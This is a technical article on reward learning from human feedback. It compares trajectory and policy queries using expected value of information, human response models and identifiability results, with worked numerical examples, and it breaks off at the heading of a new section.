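# Trajectory Queries and Policy Queries in Reward Learning from Human Feedback, and Their Decision-Theoretic Guarantees

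## Queries, answers and the value of an answer

In reward learning, a machine learning system estimates what a person wants from her demonstrations, corrections, or answers to questions. The estimate is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for actions she prefers. Few people can write out such a function in full. For example, someone might tell a household robot to clear the table but forget to mention the candle burning on it. When her instructions do not cover a case, the robot can either guess or ask.

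Many questions in reward learning are comparisons. The system can show a person two stretches of behaviour and ask which one she prefers, or it can describe two general ways of behaving and ask which it should adopt. Questions about stretches of behaviour are easier to answer and far more common, but questions about general ways of behaving match the choice the system must make afterwards. Determining which question is better, and by how much, requires a model of that choice, a model of how people answer, and a measure of how much an answer improves the choice.

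### The choice that the answer should improve

The usual model of the choice is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state $s_0$ and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions. Because transitions can be random, a single policy can produce many trajectories from the same start. For example, a delivery robot with a fixed policy may reach the door in two minutes on one run and get stuck behind a trolley on the next.

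Given a reward function $r$, the value of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average:

$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0,\pi\Big]$$

A system that knew $r$ would look for the policy with the highest value without asking anything. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, study a robot that does not know $r$. It has a finite list of *reward candidates* $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and a *belief* $\psi$, a probability distribution over the list. They assume that the true reward function is on the list, that the person is certain of her own preferences, and that the robot knows the transition function exactly. The first assumption is perhaps the strongest, since no answer can lead the robot to a reward function missing from the list.

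If the robot cannot ask, it should average. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved that the best policy under a belief is the policy that is best for the *mean reward*, $\bar r(s,a)=\sum_i \psi(r_i)\,r_i(s,a)$. The proof is short. Let $x^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. This count depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, and the value of the policy is the sum of $x^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Value is therefore linear in the reward, and the average can move inside the sum:

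$$\sum_i \psi(r_i)\,V_{r_i}^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} x^{\pi}(s,a)\sum_i \psi(r_i)\,r_i(s,a) = V_{\bar r}^{\pi}$$

So the robot can solve one ordinary planning problem instead of weighing every policy against every candidate. This shortcut assumes that the transition probabilities are known. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), Cohn, Maxim and colleagues point out that when they are uncertain too, planning in the averaged MDP is exact if the robot can never return to a state it has left, and only an approximation otherwise.

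Averaging over possible preferences can produce a policy that is not the best one for any of them. Suppose a guest is equally likely to love Thai food and hate Italian, or the reverse. The restaurant she loves is worth 10 to her, the other 0, and a sandwich bar 6. Each restaurant averages 5, so a host who cannot ask books the sandwich bar, even though either kind of guest would prefer one of the restaurants.

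A slightly larger example, again with invented numbers, has four equally likely reward candidates and three policies. It is easiest to picture as a one-step MDP with three actions, where each policy chooses one action.

| Policy | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Best available | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |

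If the system doesn't ask, it picks A and gets 6 on average. But half the time A is worth only 1, while some other policy on the list would have been worth 10.

### What the system can ask

In a *trajectory query* the system asks which of $k$ trajectories the person prefers. Zhang and colleagues use short trajectories with the same starting state and length, which makes them easier to compare. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did not require a common starting state and used *segments*, clips of one to two seconds cut from the system's recent behaviour. A contractor might see two clips of a simulated robot attempting a backflip and mark the better attempt. She could also call the two equally good or say that she couldn't compare them. If she couldn't compare them, the researchers discarded the pair. Answers took three to five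 seconds on average.

A language model's reply to a prompt is also a trajectory, in which the state is the text so far and each action adds the next word or part of a word. A user who picks the better of two replies to a prompt is answering a trajectory query. The query compares only two samples from a policy that could have produced many other replies.

In a *policy query*, a person compares policies themselves. The owner of a cleaning robot might have to say whether it should always finish a room before it recharges, or go back to the charger whenever the battery falls below half. Policies are one kind of decision, and a question about which of $k$ available decisions is best is called a *decision query*. Policy queries are difficult because a policy covers every state, including states the owner has never thought about. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier work on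 human-robot interaction had not put such questions to people directly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a more practical form, called policy comparison, in which an expert looks at two datasets of demonstrations, one from each of two agents, and states a preference between the agents' behaviour. The expert still sees only samples, but many of them, so a single lucky or unlucky run has less influence on the answer.

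The system can also ask narrower questions. An *action query* asks for the best action in a single state, such as whether a car approaching an amber light should brake or drive on. A *bound query* asks whether an unknown number exceeds a threshold, such as whether the reward of a state is above 0.5. It has only two possible answers, but there are infinitely many possible thresholds. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, give the example of a robotic car considering a toll road. It could ask whether its passenger would rather arrive ten minutes earlier or save a dollar on this trip. The answer would help the car choose a route, even though the question doesn't mention one. They also define the *decision-set query*, in which the person says which of $k$ groups of decisions contains the best one. For example, the car could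 ask whether the best route is among the motorways or the back roads.

If the person answers without error, each kind of answer puts a different constraint on her reward function. The answer to an action query compares two actions, assuming the car behaves as well as possible afterwards. The answer to a bound query limits a single number. The answer to a policy query ranks the expected values of two policies, each an average over everything that might happen under that policy. The simplest reading of an answer to a trajectory query is that one sequence has a higher total reward than the other.

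All of these are *k-response queries*, questions with exactly $k$ possible answers. Cohn and colleagues (2014) define a query entirely by its answer probabilities, $P(j \mid r)$, the probability that the person gives answer $j$ if her reward function is $r$. Two questions with different wording are the same query if these probabilities agree. This definition makes proofs simple, but it leaves out how hard a question is to understand, and much depends on where the probabilities come from.

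### How the person answers

A *response model* supplies those probabilities. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, work with three realistic or semi-realistic ones. Under the *noiseless* model she always picks the option with the highest value under her true reward function, and some fixed rule breaks ties. The *constant-noise* model gives each of the other $k-1$ options the same small probability $\beta$, so that she picks the best one with probability $1-(k-1)\beta$. In the *logistic* model the probability depends on how much better one option is than another. If $u_r(x)$ is the value of option $x$ under reward function $r$, then

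$$P(x \mid r) = \frac{e^{\gamma u_r(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{\gamma u_r(y)}}$$

where the sum runs over the options in the question and $\gamma$ controls how sharply she discriminates. With two options this is the *Bradley-Terry model*, the usual choice in learning from pairwise preferences. When the options differ in value by $1/\gamma$, she picks the worse one a little more than 26% of the time. When they differ by $5/\gamma$, mistakes fall below 1%.

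The two noisy models predict different patterns of mistakes. Under constant noise, the rater is as likely to err when the options differ greatly in value as when they are nearly tied. The logistic model makes near ties almost a coin flip and large mistakes extremely rare, which seems too optimistic about large mistakes because people sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues combined the two by fitting a logistic model to the comparisons while assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With two options, this leaves an error rate of at least 5%, however obvious the answer.

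Whatever the model, the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of each candidate is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the answer under that candidate:

$$\psi(r \mid j) \propto P(j \mid r)\,\psi(r)$$

Suppose the system with policies A, B and C queries her with "B or C?" and she answers B. Policy B is better under $r_1$ and $r_2$, and C is better under $r_3$ and $r_4$. If her answers are noiseless, $r_1$ and $r_2$ now have probability 0.5 each, and $r_3$ and $r_4$ have probability 0. With constant noise of 10%, $r_1$ and $r_2$ have probability 0.45 each, and $r_3$ and $r_4$ have 0.05 each.

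For trajectories, a model must also specify what she compares when she looks at two clips, and this choice matters more than the form of the noise. Christiano and colleagues assume that she compares the total reward within each clip. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this works for short trajectories, because a person may favour a path for a reward that lies beyond its end. In their model she picks the trajectory closest to what she would do herself, based on the distance between that trajectory and her own, added up step by step. The same answer therefore supports different conclusions under the two assumptions.

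*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) raises a third doubt, which is that the Bradley-Terry model typically assumes that a person responds only to which trajectory has the higher reward, without accounting for what she pays attention to. The paper's own model gives each feature of the behaviour a separate weight on each question, and a weight of zero means that she answered as if the feature did not exist. The robot sets these weights before it asks, so they are assumptions about her attention, and a wrong assumption would presumably introduce error directly into the belief.

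### What an answer is worth

Before it asks, the system doesn't know which answer it will get. It can still work out, for each possible answer, what it would believe afterwards and how good its best policy would then be. The average of these values, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, is the *expected posterior utility* (EPU) of the query:

$$\mathrm{EPU}(q,\psi) = \sum_j P(j;\psi)\,\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\psi\mid j}$$

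Here $P(j;\psi)$ is the probability of answer $j$ under the present belief, and $V^{\pi}_{\psi\mid j}$ is the expected value of policy $\pi$ under the belief that follows answer $j$. The *expected value of information* (EVOI) is what the system gains over acting at once:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q,\psi) = \mathrm{EPU}(q,\psi) - \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\psi}$$

If the system asks "B or C?" and answers are noiseless, there are two cases. If she says B, only $r_1$ and $r_2$ remain, where B averages 10, A averages 6 and C is worthless, so the system adopts B. If she says C, it adopts C and again gets 10. The EPU is 10 and the EVOI is 10 − 6 = 4. A system that learned the reward function exactly would get 10.5, so this two-answer question gains 4 of the possible 4.5 points. The question "Which of A, B and C is best?" would gain all 4.5, even though the answer would be A under both $r_1$ and $r_3$ and so wouldn't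 distinguish them. Asking for the best decision always has the highest possible EVOI, as Cohn and colleagues note in the 2014 paper, but the question needs one possible answer for each decision, and the number of policies is usually enormous.

The bound query "Is policy A worth more than 5?" also splits the four candidates two and two. If she says yes, $r_1$ and $r_3$ remain, and the system stays with A and gets 11. If she says no, $r_2$ and $r_4$ remain, where A is worth 1 and B and C average 5 each. The EPU is 8 and the EVOI only 2. Both queries give one bit of information about the reward function, but the bound query is worth half as much as the other. Many systems choose their queries by information alone. *Asking Smarter Questions*, for instance, picks the query with the highest mutual information between the answer and the reward weights, a rule that would rate these two queries equally.

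EVOI can be zero, but it is never negative. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that the system would adopt without asking. Averaged over the possible answers, the updated beliefs give back the original belief, so the expected value of $\pi_0$ averages out to what it was before. After each answer, the best policy is at least as good as $\pi_0$ under the same updated belief. Hence

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\psi} = \sum_j P(j;\psi)\,V^{\pi_0}_{\psi\mid j} \le \sum_j P(j;\psi)\,\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\psi\mid j}$$

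which is a case of Jensen's inequality. In plain terms, the system can always ignore the answer. The inequality is strict only if some answer with positive probability makes another policy strictly better than $\pi_0$, so a question that could never change the system's mind about what to do has no value, however much it reveals.

A single answer can still lower the system's expected value. When she says that A is not worth more than 5, the expected value drops from 6 to 5, so asking seems to have made things worse. Cohn and colleagues dealt with this in their 2010 paper by judging the old policy and the new one under the same updated belief. The old choice, A, is now worth 1 and the new choice is worth 5, so the answer gained 4 points. The system had overestimated A, and the answer kept it from acting on that mistake. Measured this way, the gain from each answer is also never negative, and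 the average gain is still the EVOI. Here the gain is 0 for yes and 4 for no, which averages to 2.

The guarantee is relative to the system's own beliefs and assumes that its response model is right. If the model includes the noise in her answers, noise only lowers the value of the question. When she errs on "B or C?" with known probability 0.1, the EVOI falls from 4 to 3, and at an error rate of 0.4 it reaches zero, because the system then does just as well to keep A. A system that wrongly treats her answers as noiseless can end up worse off by asking. It follows every answer, and if she is in fact choosing at random, it gets 5 on average, one point less than if it had not asked.

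Questions also take up the person's time, so Cohn and colleagues (2010) subtract a penalty for asking from each query's expected gain. The robot asks the query with the highest result, or nothing if no result is positive. In a test on a grid of nine states, the robot could ask about the reward of one state. The query with the highest expected gain raised long-run reward by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for a random query and 1.34 for the best single query chosen with hindsight. A simulated operator always answered correctly, so the figures measure how much the choice of question matters, not how people cope with the questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same subtraction for agents that must decide whether to clarify a request. It adds that an action can also have information value if the user will correct a wrong move.

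As defined here, EVOI is *myopic*, meaning that it measures the value of one question on the assumption that the system acts immediately afterwards. Maximising it still takes a lot of computation, since each candidate query requires a new belief and a new planning problem for every possible answer. Researchers therefore often maximise the *expected utility of selection* (EUS), the average value that the person would get if the system carried out the option she picked, and build the query by *greedy construction*, one option at a time. When no prior belief is available, Viappiani and Boutilier instead use *minimax regret*, the smallest worst-case loss that any single decision can guarantee.

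Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and showed people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They report that choosing pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks. They wanted to choose pairs by expected value of information instead, but left that to future work.

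## Whether answers about trajectories determine the best action

The system must choose a policy, and a policy query is about that choice. A person answering trajectory queries considers only single runs, and her ranking of runs does not always reveal which policy she would prefer.

### A sure thing and a gamble

A constructed example shows how answers about trajectories can fail to determine the best action. A system must choose once between two policies, and three outcomes are possible. The bad outcome is worth 0 to the person, the good one 10, and the middling one $m$, which is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Policy Safe always leads to the middling outcome. Policy Risky leads to the good or the bad outcome with equal probability.

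| Policy | $m=3$ | $m=7$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Risky | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best available | 5 | 7 | 6 |

If the system acts without asking, it gets 5 on average from either policy. If it knew $m$, it would get 6, so no question can be worth more than 1.

Every trajectory ends in one of the three outcomes. A person who answers without noise prefers good to middling, middling to bad and good to bad, whether $m$ is 3 or 7. Each answer therefore has the same probability under both reward candidates, so updating by Bayes' rule does not change the belief. The EVOI of every trajectory query is 0, however many the system asks.

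The query "Safe or Risky?" has an EVOI of 1. She answers Safe if $m=7$ and Risky if $m=3$, so the system always adopts the better policy, and the EPU is $\tfrac12\cdot 7+\tfrac12\cdot 5=6$.

With logistic answers and $\gamma=1$, trajectory queries are worth a little. Asked to choose between the middling and the bad outcome, she picks middling with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7}}\approx 0.9991 \ \text{ if } m=7, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 0.9526 \ \text{ if } m=3.$$

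She says "middling" with probability 0.9758 on average. That answer raises the probability of $m=7$ from 0.5 to 0.5119, so Safe is now worth 5.0477 and the system adopts it. If she says "bad", $m$ is almost certainly 3, and the system adopts Risky and gets 5. The EPU is $0.9758\times 5.0477+0.0242\times 5\approx 5.047$, and the EVOI is about 0.047.

For the query "Safe or Risky?", the two policies differ in value by 2 either way. She answers "Safe" with probability 0.881 if $m=7$ and 0.119 if $m=3$. After the answer "Safe", the Safe policy has an expected value of $0.881\times 7+0.119\times 3\approx 6.52$. After the answer "Risky", the system gets 5. The two answers are equally likely, so the EPU is about 5.76 and the EVOI is 0.76, about sixteen times that of the trajectory query.

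This calculation assumes that she compares policies as precisely as she compares outcomes, which favors the policy query because policies are harder to picture. Even so, the trajectory query would do as well as the policy query only if her $\gamma$ for policies fell below about 0.047, less than a twentieth of her $\gamma$ for outcomes.

Safe is the better policy if the gap between bad and middling is larger than the gap between middling and good. The order of the three outcomes, which is *ordinal* information, doesn't determine the relative sizes of these gaps, which are *cardinal* information.

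### Reward functions that produce the same answers

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) identified the changes to a reward function that would leave every answer of a given kind the same. If one of those changes alters the best policy, even unlimited answers of that kind cannot determine what the system should do.

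In this setting, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ may depend on the state $s'$ that the action leads to, and a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\delta^t$, where $\delta<1$ is the *discount factor*. Four kinds of change to the reward matter most here.

*Potential shaping* gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, which is zero for terminal states, and adds $\delta\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step. Roughly, it adds reward when a robot approaches its charger and subtracts that reward when the robot moves away. *Positive scaling* multiplies all rewards by a positive constant. *Redistribution* changes the rewards of an action's possible results but keeps their average, for example by changing the rewards for Risky's good and bad outcomes from 10 and 0 to 8 and 2. A *zero-preserving monotonic transformation* keeps the order of the single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero, but may stretch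 or shrink the gaps. Changing $m$ from 3 to 7 is one example.

Shaping, scaling and redistribution never change which policies are best, but a monotonic transformation can. Skalse and colleagues give an exact test. A new reward $R'$ has the same optimal policies as $R$ if and only if some function $\Psi$ satisfies, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R'(s,a,S')+\delta\,\Psi(S')\big]\le \Psi(s),$$

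with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under $R$. The function $\Psi$ then turns out to be the value of each state under $R'$ when the system behaves as well as possible. In other words, the old best actions must attain the new best value, and no other action may.

The results for comparisons depend on whether the person giving feedback sees full trajectories from a starting state or *fragments*, which are finite stretches of a trajectory that can begin anywhere and differ in length.

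| Kind of answer | Changes that leave every answer the same | Can they alter the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless, fragments | Scaling; in some environments, every zero-preserving monotonic transformation | Yes, in some environments |
| Noiseless, full trajectories | At least scaling and shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start | Yes, in some environments |
| Logistic, fragments | None that affects a possible step | No |
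| Logistic, full trajectories | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start | No |
| Noiseless, lotteries of full trajectories | Scaling and shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start | No |

The table leaves out changes to the rewards of steps that can never happen, because these changes have no effect. Comparisons of full trajectories cannot detect shaping if $\Phi$ is equal at all the starting states. Shaping adds $\delta^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return of a fragment of $n$ steps, because the intermediate terms cancel. As $n$ grows, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, so the return of every full trajectory shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes.

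How much a noiseless ranking leaves undetermined depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, worth 1 and $1+\delta$. A person's indifference between taking the lower-reward action twice and the higher-reward action once reveals the ratio of the rewards. The one-round choice between Safe and Risky allows no such comparison, but the same method would work if the system could play two rounds. Two middling outcomes would be worth 6 or 14 in total, and a good outcome followed by a bad one would be worth 10, so a single noiseless comparison of these trajectories would show which policy is better.

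A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories, and every policy produces one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that consistent preferences over lotteries determine a person's utilities up to the choice of zero point and unit, and the last row of the table gives the equivalent result for rewards. To measure $m$, one could offer her a choice between the middling outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the good outcome with probability $p$ and the bad one otherwise, then find the $p$ at which she is indifferent. That $p$ is 0.3 if $m=3$ and 0.7 if $m=7$. "Safe or Risky?" is the same offer at $p=0.5$, the only value that matters for this decision.

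Trajectory answers do have an advantage if the environment may change later. Suppose $m$ is 7, and compare a person who values good and bad at 10 and 0 with one who values them at 8 and 2. Both answer "Safe", since Risky is worth 5 to each of them. If the chance of the good outcome later rises to 80%, Risky is worth 8 to the first person and 6.8 to the second, so they now want different policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an action's transition probabilities change, two reward functions that differ only by redistribution can disagree by any amount about the action's average reward. Demonstrations of good behaviour have the same weakness as answers about policies. Logistic comparisons of good with bad would distinguish the two people, but only by how often they make mistakes, which is about once in 22,000 answers for the first person and once in 400 for the second.

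### What a person's mistakes reveal

Noise normally destroys information, so it seems odd that logistic answers leave less open than noiseless ones. The reason is that the logistic model ties the rate of mistakes to the size of the gap. If $P$ is the probability that she prefers trajectory $x$ to trajectory $y$, and $G$ is total reward, then

$$G(x)-G(y)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, if a person picks middling over bad 95.26% of the time, the gap between the two is 3, and if they do so 99.91% of the time, the gap is 7. If $\gamma$ is unknown, the answers still determine the ratios between gaps, which are enough to choose a policy.

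A query can therefore be more useful when the person answering is less precise. At $\gamma=0.3$, the EVOI of the middling-versus-bad query rises from 0.047 to 0.18, because the person now errs often enough for her error rates to differ noticeably, while the EVOI of "Safe or Risky?" falls from 0.76 to 0.29. With still more noise, both queries lose their value.

All of this depends on the form of the noise. Under the constant-noise model, she errs equally often whether $m$ is 3 or 7, so the trajectory query is again worth nothing. The query can do harm if the system assumes logistic noise but she errs for other reasons. Suppose she clicks the wrong button in 5% of all comparisons. Under the logistic model, the expected error rate is 4.7% if $m=3$ and 0.09% if $m=7$, so as the data grow, the system's probability that $m=3$ approaches 1 and it adopts Risky, whatever the true value of $m$. If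 $m$ is really 7, it loses 2 points, and more answers only increase its confidence in the wrong value. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps only if the assumed share is about right.

Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise carry no cardinal information, and that their results assume unlimited data. The system must learn the exact probability of each answer, which means asking about the same pair repeatedly, but a person who remembers her previous answer gives no new evidence. How many comparisons a good policy needs is a separate problem, but a system that learns from rare mistakes will need many.

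### Judging the outcome or the decision

The calculations above assume that a person judges a trajectory by its total reward. For short segments, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the *partial return* model and argue that it is wrong. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car scraping the wall but avoiding a crash. The second clip has the lower total reward because of the scrape, but most people would presumably still call it the better driving.

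They propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same if the system first takes action $a$. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the probability that she prefers one segment to another is a logistic function of the difference in regret. If nothing in the environment is random, the sum simplifies to $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ minus the segment's reward and the value of its last state. The car heading for the wall then does badly because its last state is worth so little.

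In a random environment, the regret of a decision doesn't depend on luck. If $m=3$, Risky has a regret of 0 even when it ends badly, while Safe has a regret of 2. A person who judges by regret therefore prefers a clip of a lost gamble to a clip of Safe, although she gets 0 from the first and 3 from the second. If $m=7$, she prefers the clip of Safe. This trajectory query is worth 1 without noise and 0.76 with logistic noise, the same as the policy query "Safe or Risky?", because she is effectively answering that query when she compares the clips. Whether trajectory answers determine the best action therefore depends on whether people judge outcomes or decisions.

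Knox and colleagues use a similar gamble as a counterexample to the partial return model. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either $-10$ or a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is best if the prize is 11, since it averages 0.5, but the safe action is best if the prize is 9, since the risky one then averages $-0.5$. A person who compares rewards without noise ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both tasks, so her answers are the same even though the best actions differ.

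The problem also arises in deterministic tasks. In a second counterexample, with numbers invented here, an agent can leave a room directly for a penalty of 10 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a penalty of 4, for a total of 8, and worse if each has a penalty of 6, for a total of 12. A person who sees only single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed segment length by making the detour longer than any segment.

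Even with logistic noise, comparisons under the partial return model do not always determine the best policy. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step leaves all comparisons of equally long segments unchanged, since both totals rise by the same amount. But if the task ends when the agent reaches its goal, the constant can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that loses 1 point per step does best to reach the goal quickly, but adding 2 points to every step makes it better to avoid the goal forever. Skalse and colleagues' result for logistic comparisons of fragments avoids this problem only because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including an empty one. Raters who are shown only pairs of equally long clips never make such comparisons. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers often force every run of a task to have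 the same length.

For the regret model, they prove the opposite. They call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited answers about all pairs of segments of a given length always lead to a reward function with the right set of optimal policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. So the segments she ranks highest are the optimal ones, and together they contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward function that reproduces her ranking must have the same top segments and therefore the same optimal policies. The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it holds with or without noise.

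The theorem is correct, but it relies on a strong assumption. A person whose ranking always puts optimal behaviour first already knows the optimal policy, and the system only has to recover it from the ranking. The assumption is reasonable for parking a car, but not for a task that people want a machine to do because they can't work out the best way to do it themselves.

### How people actually answered

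Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to steer a delivery van across a grid of roads. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a dollar or two on most moves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

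They scored each model by its average log loss on unseen answers, where lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These losses mean the partial return model gave the actual answer a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret clearly predicts better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The stronger evidence is that people cared about where a segment began and ended. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, the change in the value of the van's position still had a correlation of 0.3 or more with the answers.

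The policies learned from these answers differed less. With random subsets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The comparison may favour the partial-return model, because the researchers collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve that model's results. Without that batch, it produced policies worse than acting at random. In simulations on 100 generated tasks, where each model learned from answers that followed its own assumptions, the regret model did better at every dataset size.

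Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that the earlier experiment cannot show whether people judge decisions or outcomes, because nothing in the van's grid was random. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a system on such comparisons.) They separate regret from the *change in expected return*, which is the segment's reward plus the value of its last state minus the value of its first. The two measures agree in a deterministic task, but they disagree when a van risks a tunnel with a random exit and comes out in a good place, because a person who judges by the change in expected return rewards the luck. For Safe and Risky, this measure gives the same answers as partial return, so noiseless trajectory comparisons are again useless. The human evidence for the regret model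 therefore does not cover tasks with random outcomes, where the difference between the two measures matters most.

In their own experiments, the researchers tried to change how people answer. Showing participants the regret or partial return of each segment brought their answers close to the intended model, but calculating these values requires the reward function that the answers are supposed to reveal. Training people to apply one of the models also worked in the task where they had learned it. In a new task, the trained participants did not conform to one of the models at all, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings. A designer can therefore encourage people to judge decisions, but cannot yet rely on them to do so.

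### Mistaken beliefs and other models

A person may also be wrong about how the world works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that must reach a treasure on a grid. A person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If the robot knows that the grid does not wrap and assumes the regret model, it can explain her answer only by wrongly concluding that something on the left is highly rewarding.

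Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward within the segment plus $V(s_T)$, the person's own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward that will follow its last state. The system learns $r$ and $V$ together, so her belief about wrapping ends up in $V$ and does not distort $r$. They prove that if her choices follow this rule, and if she ranks segments as she would rank the futures she imagines after them, then in any pair $(r,V)$ that fits all her choices, $r$ represents her real preferences, including those over lotteries. Learning with this model also recovers a suitable reward function if she actually judges by partial return.

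The theorem is consistent with the Safe and Risky case, where ranking single runs left $m$ unknown, because Marklund and Van Roy assume preferences over every finite sequence of states and actions, whether or not the environment can produce it. Such a ranking compares "middling twice" with "good, then bad", which shows whether $m$ is above 5. A system that can only show her real runs of a one-round task cannot get that comparison. Marklund and Van Roy's model removes the regret model's dependence on correct beliefs, but it still requires cardinal information.

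*SP3O* (2026) uses a preference model between partial return and regret. The model includes a form of $Q$, so it accounts for what a viewer expects to happen after the clip without making all the assumptions of the regret model. Because of the findings of Knox and colleagues, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences between full trajectories instead of segments, which makes it harder to work out which part of a long trajectory led to the preference. The regret model is also harder to use in practice, because the system needs the best achievable value under each reward function it considers and so must repeatedly solve or approximate a planning problem as it learns. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that was slower than learning with partial return and sometimes unstable.

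### When comparisons of trajectories are enough

Trajectory comparisons identify the best policy most simply when nothing is random and each trajectory runs from its start to the end of the task. A deterministic policy then produces exactly one trajectory from each start, so comparing two trajectories is the same as comparing two policies. In the detour example, which single steps could not settle, the choice is now between losing 8 or 12 points and losing 10. The dispute about how people judge segments also doesn't matter here because, as Knox and colleagues note, the regret and partial return models give identical predictions for deterministic segments that share a start and end in terminal states.

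Language models come close to this case, because each new word is just added to the reply, and a rater usually sees the whole reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that most such training treats the reply as a single decision, for which the different preference models coincide. Noiseless rankings of replies would be enough if a language model could give the best reply to every prompt. But real models have limited capacity, and training that improves the answers to some prompts can make others worse. Suppose one version of a model writes slightly better emails and another gives much safer medical advice. Choosing between them means weighing a small gain on some prompts against a large gain on others, just as choosing Risky means weighing a possible gain against a possible loss.

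*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only ordinal feedback can always select the most preferred of the available language models. Rankings of replies to the same prompt do not show how a person would weigh a better reply to one prompt against a worse reply to another. The paper also reports that performance on some samples fell steadily during standard preference training, so such trade-offs occur in practice. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model does give estimates of how much better one reply is than another. However, these estimates depend on an assumed link between the gap in reward and how often people choose the worse reply, and the resulting trade-offs will be wrong if that link is wrong.

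Even a correct noise model assumes that a single number can measure how good a trajectory is. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study a person who cares about several things at once, such as speed and safety, and may call two trajectories incomparable. Drago and colleagues treat such an answer as evidence that her goals conflict instead of discarding it, but in their setting there is in general no single best policy for the answers to identify.

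A few numerical answers can supply information that rankings lack. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that preference data alone cannot guarantee the best outcome, and gives a method that limits the loss by adding a small amount of cardinal feedback. The amount needed grows only logarithmically with the amount of preference data, and people can provide it by flagging especially poor replies or stating how strong a preference is. In the Safe and Risky example, one reliable statement that the middling outcome is closer in value to the good one than to the bad one would be worth a full point, as much as a noiseless answer to the policy query.

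## Why a single question can be limited to a choice between policies

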